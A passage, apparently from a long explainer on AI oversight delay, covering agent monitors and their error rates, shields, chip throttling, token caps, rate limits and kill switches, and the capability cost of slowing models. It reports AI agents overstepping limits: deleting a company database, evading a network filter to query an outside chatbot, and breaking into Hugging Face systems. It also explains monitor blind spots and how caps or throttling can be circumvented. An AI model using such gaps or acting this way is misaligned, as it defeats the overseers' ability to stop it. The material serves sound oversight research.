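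An inline monitor, like a human in the loop, holds each action until its check is finished, so its delay only slows the work. A monitor that runs while the agent keeps working is more like a human on the loop, and its delay adds to the oversight delay.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

The fastest monitors are fixed rules, which compare a number or setting with a limit. A broker's software uses one when it rejects an oversized order. An interlock is a fixed rule built into equipment, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open.

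A classifier learns from examples to sort actions into categories such as safe and unsafe. Some read the agent's commands, and others inspect the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers of the second kind that run at every token the model writes. A language-model monitor reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed action, and can reason about whether they fit together.

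*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) timed two monitors on 277 steps of an agent built on GPT-5.5. The agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, took 0.15 seconds to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry, the researchers' own monitor, took 1.57 seconds and also gave a reason. Llama Guard was faster, despite having twice as many weights, because it wrote 3 tokens on average, compared with Safety Sentry's 78.

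| Monitor | Delay | What it can judge | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule or interlock | Millionths to thousandths of a second | A measured number or state, such as a price, a distance or a count of deletions | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Classifier with a bare verdict | 0.15 s (Llama Guard) | Whether an action resembles known dangerous ones | Circumstances that take reasoning to recognise |
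| Language model that gives reasons | 1.57 s (Safety Sentry) | Whether an action fits the user's request | Limits to what the user has permitted |

With Safety Sentry inline, the agent takes about 11 steps per minute instead of 16. Most operators could probably accept that. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which only 14.8 percent of deployed agents had delays that their teams considered critical. Voice agents are an exception, because callers notice pauses. A faster agent also needs a faster monitor. If each step took 1.5 seconds, as in the earlier example on the fastest service, Safety Sentry would double the time per step, at least on the single older chip that Chen and colleagues used.

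### Run, ask or refuse

Many commands are fine if the user wants them and harmful otherwise, so a monitor that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" will often get them wrong. Safety Sentry can allow a command, such as looking up a record, ask the user about it, as with a payment that has no amount, or refuse it, as with sending internal data to an outsider. Chen and colleagues trained it on 7,767 examples, about half from office software such as team chat, ticketing and health records.

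Safety Sentry chose correctly on 91.0 percent of 1,436 test steps and refused 92.7 percent of the actions it should have refused. It asked about 5.05 percent of the steps it should have allowed, and allowed 4.96 percent of the steps it should have asked about. The best general-purpose models in the comparison, which had no training for the task, chose correctly on 70 to 73 percent of steps. Part of Safety Sentry's lead must come from learning the researchers' definition of when to ask. Two language models also drafted the correct answers, although the researchers checked the whole test set.

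In 34 percent of the test steps, the right answer was to ask a person. At 11 steps per minute, a single agent would generate almost four questions a minute. Ordinary work should need far fewer, but the needless questions alone could overwhelm a reviewer. If the twenty agents from the earlier example took 300 harmless actions per minute, the monitor would flag 15 of them for the reviewer, who can check three.

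Operators can change how often it asks without retraining it. The monitor gives each answer a probability, and unless "refuse" is the most likely, it lets the action run if:

P(run) ÷ (P(run) + P(ask)) ≥ threshold

Suppose the monitor gives "run" 60 percent, "ask" 30 percent and "refuse" 10 percent. The ratio is 0.67. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, so the monitor would ask for the password manager and let the action run for the ticketing system. People therefore still decide how much risk to accept, but once per system instead of once per action.

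When Chen and colleagues tried the monitor on an email service that was not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 85.4 percent. It still refused 93.6 percent of the actions it should have, but its rate of needless questions rose to 16.5 percent. An operator who connects an agent to new software should therefore expect more interruptions at first.

### A robot that has to stop in half a second

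Some dangers develop too quickly for a language model to respond to. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested four small models from 2024 and 2025 as controllers of a humanoid robot working beside a person. Most of the tests used text, with scripted commands and simulated sensor readings. The robot had to stay below 30 percent of its top speed when a person was within a metre, and stop if the person came within half a metre or the camera disconnected. The benchmark allowed half a second to respond to a camera disconnection.

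The three cloud models took a median of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds per command, enough time for a robot walking at one metre per second to cover about five metres. They were slow partly because they had to query the sensors before moving the robot. Shortening the conversation history reduced the medians to between 3.7 and 4.5 seconds. A fourth model, run on a local computer, took 1.26 seconds. Bajrami and colleagues describe even the fastest model as an order of magnitude too slow, but the local model exceeded the limit by a factor of only 2.5.

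However, the local model was also the least reliable. In five sessions of 100 commands with the full history, it broke the safety rules 156 times. GPT-4o-mini broke them 19 times, Claude Haiku 4.5 four times and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. In a simulation, a larger local model broke no rules but refused 62 percent of its commands outright.

Bajrami and colleagues recommend leaving time-critical stops to fixed monitors on the robot, which can react within milliseconds. They would use language models for rules that no sensor can check, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. Newer models on faster hardware would narrow the speed gap, but enforcing a distance limit requires no reasoning, so using a language model for it would gain little.

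A fixed rule can still fail if its information is wrong. In 3 of the 61 violations by cloud models, the measured distance was acceptable but the true distance was not. A fixed rule using the same measurement would have made the same mistake.

### Guarding against what the sensor hasn't shown yet

A monitor's information can also be out of date. A shield is a monitor that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields designed to work with delayed observations.

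To build a shield, engineers first describe the possible states of the world, such as the positions and speeds of a car and a pedestrian, and mark the unsafe ones. A program then treats the situation as a game against the environment and works out, for each state, which actions leave the agent a way to stay safe whatever happens next. The shield allows those actions and replaces all others. Because the program does most of this work in advance, the shield can respond quickly.

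With a delay, the shield has access only to an earlier state and the agent's own actions since then. It therefore computes every state the world may have reached since, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who can move at up to two metres per second. If the car's information is half a second old, the pedestrian may be up to a metre from where they were last observed, in any direction. If it is 1.5 seconds old, they may be up to three metres away. The shield has to brake as if they had moved to the most dangerous spot within that distance, even if they are standing still. A guard with a 15-second delay, like that of a driver regaining an overview, would have to allow for 30 metres in every direction, and the car could hardly drive down a busy street.

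In the simulated driving tests by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the shields prevented every collision but braked earlier as the delay grew. The researchers measured the cost in a simpler simulation, in which a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it:

| Delay in steps | Interventions per 2,000 steps | Treasures collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.9 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 107.5 | 34.3 |
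| 2 | 114.1 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 122.0 | 26.8 |

A three-step delay led to 34 percent more interventions and 37 percent fewer treasures. More than half of the loss in treasures came from the first step of delay.

The guarantee holds only if the model's assumptions are true. The model assumes that a pedestrian moves at no more than two metres per second, but people can run faster than that. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) also tests probabilistic shields, which are based on how likely a danger is instead of always assuming the worst case. They can interfere less, but they leave some risk.

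Nobody can list every state that a coding agent's commands might produce, so a full shield for one is unrealistic. The principle still works for simple quantities. Suppose several agents share a budget of $5,000 and can together spend up to $20 per second, but the guard's records run a minute behind. The agents may already have spent another $1,200, so the guard must stop them when its records show $3,800. If the delay were ten seconds, it could let them continue until the records showed $4,800.

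### Small error rates, many errors

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code combines different kinds of check. Fixed rules allow edits within the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A language model checks everything else, first with a one-token verdict that errs on the side of blocking. The model reasons about the action and decides again only if that verdict is "block".

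In tests that Anthropic reported in March 2026, the one-token check blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. Adding the reasoning stage cut false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. The second stage reviews only the actions that the first one flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but can't catch one that the first stage missed. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

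Checking actions in two stages saves time because most actions never reach the slower stage. If the stages took as long as Llama Guard and Safety Sentry did, a harmless action would wait about 0.28 seconds on average instead of 1.57.

Even a monitor with a low error rate makes many mistakes when agents take so many actions. In eight hours, the twenty agents would take 144,000 actions. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, a monitor with Anthropic's error rates would block 12 of the roughly 14 dangerous actions and miss two. It would also block about 576 harmless actions, so only 2 percent of its blocks would be justified. A person who had to review all of them would soon expect every block to be a false alarm.

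Anthropic's software sends most blocks back to the agent with the reason, so the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. Only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session does it bring in a person or, if nobody is available, end the session. After a false block, the agent therefore usually has to make one more attempt.

People also make mistakes at scale, and they make more of them than the automated monitor does. The monitor's block rate stayed flat through long sessions in which human testers got worse. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those in which people approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the monitor. This evidence is weaker, because users chose between manual approval and the monitor themselves and a model graded the harm,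 but it also favors the monitor.

A monitor is also easier to improve than a large group of human reviewers. After Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested the monitor with deliberately difficult cases, Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. The miss rate on such cases fell from 12 to 7 percent. An operator can install such an update everywhere at once.

### Do monitors and people miss the same things?

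If the same monitor checks every agent, its blind spots apply to all of them. The problem may be worse when the agent and the monitor are similar models, since a misunderstanding that leads the agent to propose an action could also lead the monitor to allow it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the PR's history. An agent trying to finish the task could easily make the same mistake.

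One remedy is to give the monitor different information. Anthropic's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive but mistaken argument. Including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the monitor worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. A fixed rule is even more independent because applying it involves no interpretation.

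Adding a person may help less than expected. In Anthropic's test, the monitor missed 116 of the planted commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. That is about 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent of planted commands overall, so the commands the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people too. Together, the monitor and the testers would have caught 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the monitor alone. A careful expert with more time might add more than these testers did.

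### Alarms that wait for a person

A monitor that only raises an alarm can leave most of the oversight delay in place. In March 2026, Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* described a system that reviewed coding sessions only after they had ended. It had covered tens of millions of sessions and passed about 1,000 moderate alerts to people, a manageable number, but any harm had already happened by then.

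OpenAI has since begun checking its models' actions sooner after they happen. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to a full investigation, followed by a human response. In August the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

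The agent from the earlier examples could complete about 430 actions in that hour at standard speed, or 2,350 on the fastest service. Once someone decides to intervene, a central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The agent could complete about 4 more actions in that time at standard speed, or 23 on the fastest service. As at Knight Capital, most of the delay comes before anyone decides to stop the system.

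Pausing by default when staff are unsure is an improvement, because the system no longer keeps running while they hesitate. Software can respond to clear violations without waiting for staff. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. If Control Room itself fails, it also stops model output, so models aren't left running with no way to halt them.

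Automatic pauses are harder to apply when no single action is clearly wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. The company therefore added a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it until the user reviews it. Such a monitor will always be somewhat late, however fast it runs, because it can't detect the problem until several steps have been taken.

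Better software can at least avoid adding to that wait. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tested monitors that keep reading a system's logs while they reason, instead of alternating between the two. On 34 tasks, these monitors found faults such as memory leaks considerably sooner, with about the same accuracy.

None of these systems is complete. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If a monitor handles everything else, a user who reviews five such changes a day for two minutes each would spend ten minutes on them.

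## How can an AI system be slowed on purpose?

An operator can slow a model's thinking so that a person can read along, or make an agent act less often so that reviewers have the seconds to hours they need to judge what it is doing. A company or government can slow the development of new models, which gives institutions weeks or months to deliberate. Limits on action usually protect more than limits on thinking, because an agent can do a lot of damage with a very short command.

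### Throttling the chip

Throttling slows a system without stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose building throttling into the chips that run language models. The Princeton researchers worry that a capable model could switch off safeguards that run as software on the same machine, so they designed controls that no software can access. The controls can also slow a model by varying amounts, which is useful when nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous.

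A graphics chip does its arithmetic in many separate cores. Each core has a small, fast store called shared memory. All the cores also use a larger store, the L2 cache, which keeps recent data close by so that the chip doesn't have to fetch it from main memory again. Ma and Forzani chose four things to restrict: the size of the L2 cache, the delay before it responds, the rate at which it sends data, and the number of simultaneous accesses to shared memory. They simulated cutting each to an eighth of its normal level or, for the delay, making it eight times as long:

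| What the control restricts | Speed lost when reading a prompt | Speed lost when writing tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache response rate | 66% | 19% |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

The delay slows writing because the chip does little arithmetic with each piece of data it fetches, so the cores sit idle while they wait. When the model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, so a core waiting for one piece of data can work on another.

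Cache size matters for reading a prompt because the cores use the same data many times. If the cache is too small to hold that data, the chip has to keep fetching it from main memory. Writing a response reuses much less data, so a small cache hardly slows it.

The delay is the most useful control for an overseer because agents reason and issue commands by writing. If the result carried over to GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard service, an 80 percent cut would slow it from 54 tokens per second to about 11, still twice as fast as an average person reads. The agent from the earlier examples would need 38 seconds per action instead of about 8. While a reviewer spent two minutes on one action, the agent would complete 3 more instead of 14. But the same cut would slow GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast service from about 375 tokens per second to 75, which is still faster than that model's Standard service.

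The controls respond much faster than a person could. Each one switches within a single tick of the chip's clock. After a cut to the response rate or to shared memory, prompt reading settled at its new speed within about 7,000 ticks. A smaller cache took about 80,000 ticks to have its full effect, because data already in the closed-off part stays usable until the chip moves on to other data. At 1.41 billion ticks per second, 80,000 ticks is about 57 microseconds. (Ma and Forzani give about 50 milliseconds, which seems to be a mistake.) A person takes about 4,000 times as long to react to a light. The chip would also have to verify that the order to throttle came from someone authorized to give it, which would probably take longer than the switch itself.

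The best control depends on how many requests the chip is handling at once. Somewhere between about 500 and 1,000 requests, writing starts to behave like prompt reading, so the other three controls become effective and the longer delay no longer is. An operator could combine controls, but most pairs slowed the model less than their separate effects would suggest, because the tighter bottleneck reduces the effect of the other.

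Throttling the memory also slows other work less than switching off cores does. Ma and Forzani tried the controls on six programs unrelated to language models, such as graphics and scientific computing. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. The limit on shared memory slowed one of the six severely, and disabling cores slowed nearly everything.

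All the throttling results come from simulations of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Ma and Forzani expect the same pattern on newer chips, which have the same kinds of memory, though the numbers may differ. The controls need little extra circuitry, but manufacturers would have to add them to new designs, and chips already in data centres would not have them. Cerebras's wafers, which keep the weights beside the arithmetic units, might respond quite differently to throttling.

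Ma and Forzani count speed as part of a model's capability. On a throttled chip, a model can produce the same answers more slowly, or an operator (or the AI system itself) can switch to a weaker model that runs at the original speed. They consider both outcomes a success, because the first gives people time to investigate and the second makes the system less capable. This is convincing for a long task, such as planning a cyberattack over several days, but less so for a short one. At a fifth of its speed, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds would have taken at most 45 seconds, which is still not long for a person to work out what was happening.

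### Token caps and slow hardware

Operators can slow a model without new chips by making the software that runs it wait before producing each token. They can easily adjust this software cap for each job, so an agent with access to customer records might get 5 tokens per second while one that summarises news articles runs at full speed. The drawback, which worries Ma and Forzani, is that an agent with enough access to the computer could remove the cap.

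A cap on tokens per minute can still let a model act in bursts. Suppose an operator allows 300 tokens per minute, about as fast as a person reads. If the software counts only the total for each minute, a model that writes 54 tokens per second can use its allowance in under six seconds and then wait for the next minute. The reader can still keep up on average, but any actions come within those few seconds. A cap on each second prevents this. The cap also has to apply to the model's token generation, because slowing only the text on the overseer's screen would leave the agent acting at full speed.

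A cap on tokens per second can even make an agent act faster, if its developer responds by cutting its reasoning. That is the obvious fix for a developer with a deadline whose agent now takes 38 seconds per action. With 40 tokens of reasoning instead of 400, an agent capped at 11 tokens per second would need less than five seconds per action, compared with more than eight before the cap. The overseer would have less time per action and less reasoning to check, and the agent would probably make more mistakes. An operator who caps tokens per second should therefore also cap the rate of actions.

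An operator could run a model on slow hardware (a slow substrate) from the start, rather than throttling a fast model when something looks wrong. The model's weights don't change, so its answers should be just as good, but an hour's reasoning might take ten hours. Weaker overseers might then be able to keep up with a stronger system. If the strong model writes 5 tokens per second, a person can read along, and a weaker model running at 54 tokens per second can write about ten tokens of analysis for each token it checks.

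Slowing an AI system helps if the overseer lacks time, but not if they lack understanding. Someone who knows calculus can check a long proof if it arrives slowly enough, but someone who has never studied calculus would need a delay long enough to learn it. On slow hardware, a model would still arrive at the same harmful plan, with the same convincing explanation, so someone has to use the extra time to find the flaw.

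### One task under four limits

Suppose a shop recalls a $20 lamp and asks an agent to refund the 600 customers who bought one. The agent misreads the records and refunds each customer's whole order, so it pays $60 on average instead of $20. It issues 12 refunds a minute and would finish in 50 minutes. If an employee notices the mistake after 20 minutes, the agent will have made 240 wrong refunds and overpaid by about $9,600.

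A rate limit caps how many actions the agent can take in a given time. At two refunds per minute, it would have made only 40 wrong refunds after 20 minutes and overpaid $1,600. But this assumes the employee would notice after 20 minutes at either speed. If the employee finds out because the hundredth customer writes in, the agent has made at least 100 wrong refunds either way, and the rate limit reduces only the losses after that.

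A step budget lets the agent take a fixed number of actions and then makes it wait until someone allows more. With a budget of 50, the agent would stop after about four minutes, so the shop would lose at most $2,000 even if nobody was watching. But if the agent put all 600 refunds in one file and submitted it with a single command, that would count as one action, so a budget in dollars would be safer. Any budget does little good if the employee extends it without looking at what the agent has done.

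A holding period is a fixed wait between the agent's decision and its execution. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, the agent can prepare refunds at full speed, and an employee who notices the mistake after 20 minutes can cancel all 240. An employee who notices after 90 minutes can cancel only 240, because the other 360 will have gone out. The holding period therefore has to be longer than the oversight delay, including the time it takes to cancel. It delays the end of the job by only an hour, however many refunds there are, unless the agent has to wait for one refund to go through before starting the next.

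The shop could also require approval only for irreversible actions. The agent would then look up the orders and prepare the refunds without asking, and an employee would approve the whole list before any money left the account. The refunds would total $36,000, although 600 lamps at $20 cost $12,000. An employee who knew the price of the lamp could spot the error in seconds, but might miss it if the agent asked 600 times for permission to pay about $60.

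| Limit | Wrong refunds if someone notices after 20 minutes | Wrong refunds if nobody looks | Time needed when nothing goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 240 | 600 | 50 minutes |
| Two refunds per minute | 40 | 600 | 5 hours |
| Budget of 50 actions | 50 | 50 | 50 minutes, plus 11 extensions |
| One-hour holding period | 0 | 600 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Approval before payment | 0 | 0 | 50 minutes, plus one review |

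If nobody is watching, the rate limit and the holding period only postpone the loss. The step budget and the approval requirement still work, because the agent has to stop until a person acts. An organisation that can't be sure someone will be watching should therefore prefer those two.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can also reduce approvals to a number a person can handle. In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies had built, about 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible. At that rate, the twenty agents from the earlier example, which together take 300 actions per minute, would need 2.4 approvals per minute. One reviewer who takes 20 seconds per action could just keep up, and by the queueing formula each request would wait about 80 seconds. If each review took two minutes, the agents would need five reviewers. The system also has to recognise which actions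 are irreversible.

### From slowing to stopping

Slowing an agent is the mildest way to intervene. An operator can also remove some of its permissions, pause it with its work saved, or shut it down for good. Starting with a mild step reduces the work lost to false alarms. For example, an operator might slow an agent to a fifth of its normal speed for ten minutes while someone investigates. If the alarm is false, the agent loses eight minutes of work. If the alarm is real and the harm grows steadily, the agent does a fifth of the damage it would have done in those ten minutes at full speed.

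When a single command could do all the damage, removing an agent's permission to delete files or make payments is safer than slowing it down, and the agent can keep reading and planning at full speed. OpenAI also distinguished thinking from acting when, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused frontier models in research runs that could execute code.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Such an order might help against a danger that builds over days, but it would come far too late if the danger built within minutes.

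According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has a research-stage safeguard that stops a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sorts the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the order takes effect. The monitoring system sends the ID of the job to stop to Control Room, OpenAI's central control system. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

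In 35 seconds, GPT-5.6 Sol can write 1,890 tokens at its Standard speed, or about 1,400 words, which take an average person six minutes to read. On the Ultrafast service it can write 26,250 tokens, or about 19,700 words, which take an hour and 23 minutes. Those figures are for a single instance, and a large training job may run many at once. Thirty-five seconds is also almost four times as long as an agent took to delete PocketOS's database. Halting a model's output doesn't necessarily stop a program the agent has already started, so an operator may have to shut that down separately.

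Still, people can take much longer than 35 seconds to give the order. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

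Throttling would have helped here, but not enough. If the alert had automatically slowed the agent to a fifth of its speed, the agent would have done about as much in those two and a half hours as it normally does in 30 minutes. That might have limited the damage, but 30 minutes is still plenty of time to send questions to a chatbot. A working automatic stop would have ended the run more than two hours sooner.

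The failed stop also shows why operators need to test their controls. On 18 September, California's governor signed an executive order directing state officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. According to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, large models are hard to switch off because they run in many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of those centres.

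### Waiting before the next model

Slowing AI development leaves existing models running at full speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. A company that had developed a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

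Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Parekh contrasts this with an essay that OpenAI's leaders published the same day. They also want limits on how capable AI becomes, but propose no waiting period and no government role in enforcing those limits.

Institutions may well need more than 14 days. OpenAI took two months to understand its agents' unauthorised network traffic, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would roughly cover a similar delay if someone investigated during the wait. It wouldn't cover every investigation, since US regulators took almost five months to explain the 2010 flash crash.

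During the wait, a company could still use its older models to develop new ones. If only some companies wait, the others can catch up or pull ahead, so a voluntary wait may be hard to sustain. That is a good reason to require the wait by law, as Amodei suggests, though a national law wouldn't bind companies in other countries.

### Fast tools and extra copies

Slowing an agent doesn't slow the programs it starts. At 5 tokens per second, an agent needs 40 seconds to write a 200-token script, but the script then runs as fast as the computer allows. The agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files presumably ran a command that deleted them one after another. Throttling the model would have delayed that command without slowing the deletions, but a limit in the storage system could have slowed them. At ten deletions per second, deleting 48,000 files would take 80 minutes, long enough for someone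 to notice.

Running more copies can also undo much of the effect of throttling. Five copies at a fifth of the normal speed write as much in total as one copy at full speed. If the task is to search 1,000 computers for weak passwords, the five copies can divide the work and finish about as quickly as the one would. Extra copies help less with a single chain of reasoning, so throttling still delays a plan that one copy has to work out from beginning to end.

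Extra copies also reduce coverage, so operators need to limit the total output of all copies as well as the speed of each. A provider can do this for every account it serves, but a customer could get around the limit by splitting the work among several providers or running an open-weight model on their own chips.

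## What does slowing an AI system cost in capability?

The loss in capability depends mostly on whether the world changes while the model is thinking. A slowed model can still prove a theorem, though it will take longer. But in live video games, one of OpenAI's 2026 models scored 1.5 points out of 100, compared with about 44 when the games paused for each of its answers.

### When the world does not wait

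In 2024 a researcher tested how much delay a language model could tolerate in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. The player was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Software described the state of the game in text, and the model replied with a list of about ten orders, which the game carried out in sequence. A reply took 6.15 seconds on average. The researcher then held each reply back for longer and longer, leaving the model itself unchanged, and ran ten games per setting against the easiest built-in opponent:

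| Added delay | Extra seconds per reply | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 6.2 | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 12.3 | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 18.5 | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 24.6 | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 30.8 | 0 of 10 |

The first delays probably did so little harm because the game still had orders on the list to carry out while the model was late. With only ten games per setting, the difference between nine wins and seven could be chance, although the fall from ten wins to none is too large to be chance.

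The model's judgment stayed reasonable while it was losing. In one game it correctly concluded that it needed more soldiers, and it had 12,120 units of minerals to produce them, but its army was 32 workers. By the time its orders took effect, the attack had moved on.

A commenter objected that GPT-3.5 had never trained at these speeds. A player who knows they are slow would build defences that fire without orders and concentrate on the economy, so a slowed model could play better than this one did. The test would then overstate how much capability a model loses when slowed, and anyone who used it as a safety argument would think slowed models safer than they are. The researcher replied that this may apply to models whose skill comes mostly from training, but that a model which reasons at length could work out that it is too slow and change its strategy. If so, such a model would lose less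 from a slowdown than GPT-3.5 did.

Later evidence supports the commenter. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play versions of Frogger and Snake. The slowest games advanced after every 400 tokens the model wrote and the fastest after every 50, equivalent to slowing the model eightfold. When trained only on games that paused while it wrote, the model earned at least 97 percent less reward in the fastest games than in the slowest. When trained on games that kept running, it earned 18 percent less on familiar tasks and 31 percent less on an unfamiliar one.

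Live practice alone raised the score in the fastest Snake games from 0.02 to 0.55. Showing the model new positions while it was still reasoning brought the score to 0.60, and gradually increasing the pace of training from a slow start brought it to 0.85. The games were simple and the model was small, but the size of the effect suggests that much of the loss in StarCraft came from lack of practice. The capability lost by throttling a dangerous system may therefore not stay lost if the system can practise at its new speed.

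### Do newer models cope better?

Newer models play much better when the game pauses for their responses, but many of them respond too slowly for live play. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a model that only chooses among given options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol's average score fell from 44 points when the games paused during each response to 1.5 when they kept running, a drop of 97 percent. Jev's fell from 28 to 13.5, a drop of about half.

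That comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of speed. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does, in a test closer to the one in StarCraft. In a shooting game, it added delays to Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model that normally responded in about a fifth of a second. The model's average score fell from 0.33 with no added delay to 0.29 with a quarter of a second, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three. Random actions scored about 0.06. With the three-second delay, the model hit 7 percent of its targets instead of 27 percent, because they had usually moved by the time it fired.

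Extra reasoning can also lower a model's score in a live game. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a memory and several rounds of reasoning per decision, which raised its median response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. These additions improved its score when the game waited for each decision, but lowered it when the game updated 25 times a second.

### When a smaller model wins

If speed matters this much, an operator might do better with a weaker model that answers sooner. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They also varied how many bits the chips used for each number, since fewer bits make a model faster but less accurate.

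The first test simulated trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares, using second-by-second prices from 5 August 2024. Whenever a large enough gap opened between buying and selling prices, the models decided what to do, and those that answered sooner got better prices. In the second test, models earned a rating by playing the fighting game Street Fighter against one another.

| Test | Model | Response time | Result |
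| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading | 14 billion weights, 16 bits | 1,302 ms | +17.2% in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| Trading | 14 billion, mix of 4 and 8 bits | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| Trading | 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 ms | rating −0.4 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion, mix of 4 and 8 bits | 195 ms | rating 6.0 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion, 8 bits | 142 ms | rating −1.3 |

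In trading, the largest model performed best, although it took about twice as long as the next size down. The model with 7 billion weights misjudged the market, and speeding it up increased its losses. In Street Fighter, a small model won, but the smallest played too badly to benefit from its speed. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so responding in under 200 milliseconds brings no further advantage.

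The first two rows of the table come close to isolating the effect of speed, because going from 16 bits to 8 hardly changes the quality of the answers. The slower model took 63 percent longer to respond, which reduced its profit by about a quarter. The profits come from a simulation of a single turbulent day, so their size isn't realistic, but the comparison between the models is still informative.

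An operator can also combine a slow model with a fast one. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three games. A model that planned at length scored 0.92 under the lowest time pressure and 0.05 under the highest, when the game moved eight times as fast relative to the model's thinking. Adding a second model that reacted immediately and could read the planner's unfinished reasoning raised the score under the highest pressure to 0.58.

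Pan and colleagues used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, only between live games. It studied the failures of the fast model, Jev, tested corrections in paused games and wrote short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, still well below the 44 points that GPT-6.1-sol scored with the games paused. This arrangement could suit a human overseer, who has time to read the instructions before the fast model uses them. But a fast model can also repeat a bad instruction many times before anyone steps in.

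### When the world waits

A mathematical proof or a finished piece of code is usually worth about as much an hour later, so slowing the model only delays the result. The length of the delay depends on the share of the job that the model spends writing.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of changing the speed of one part of a job:

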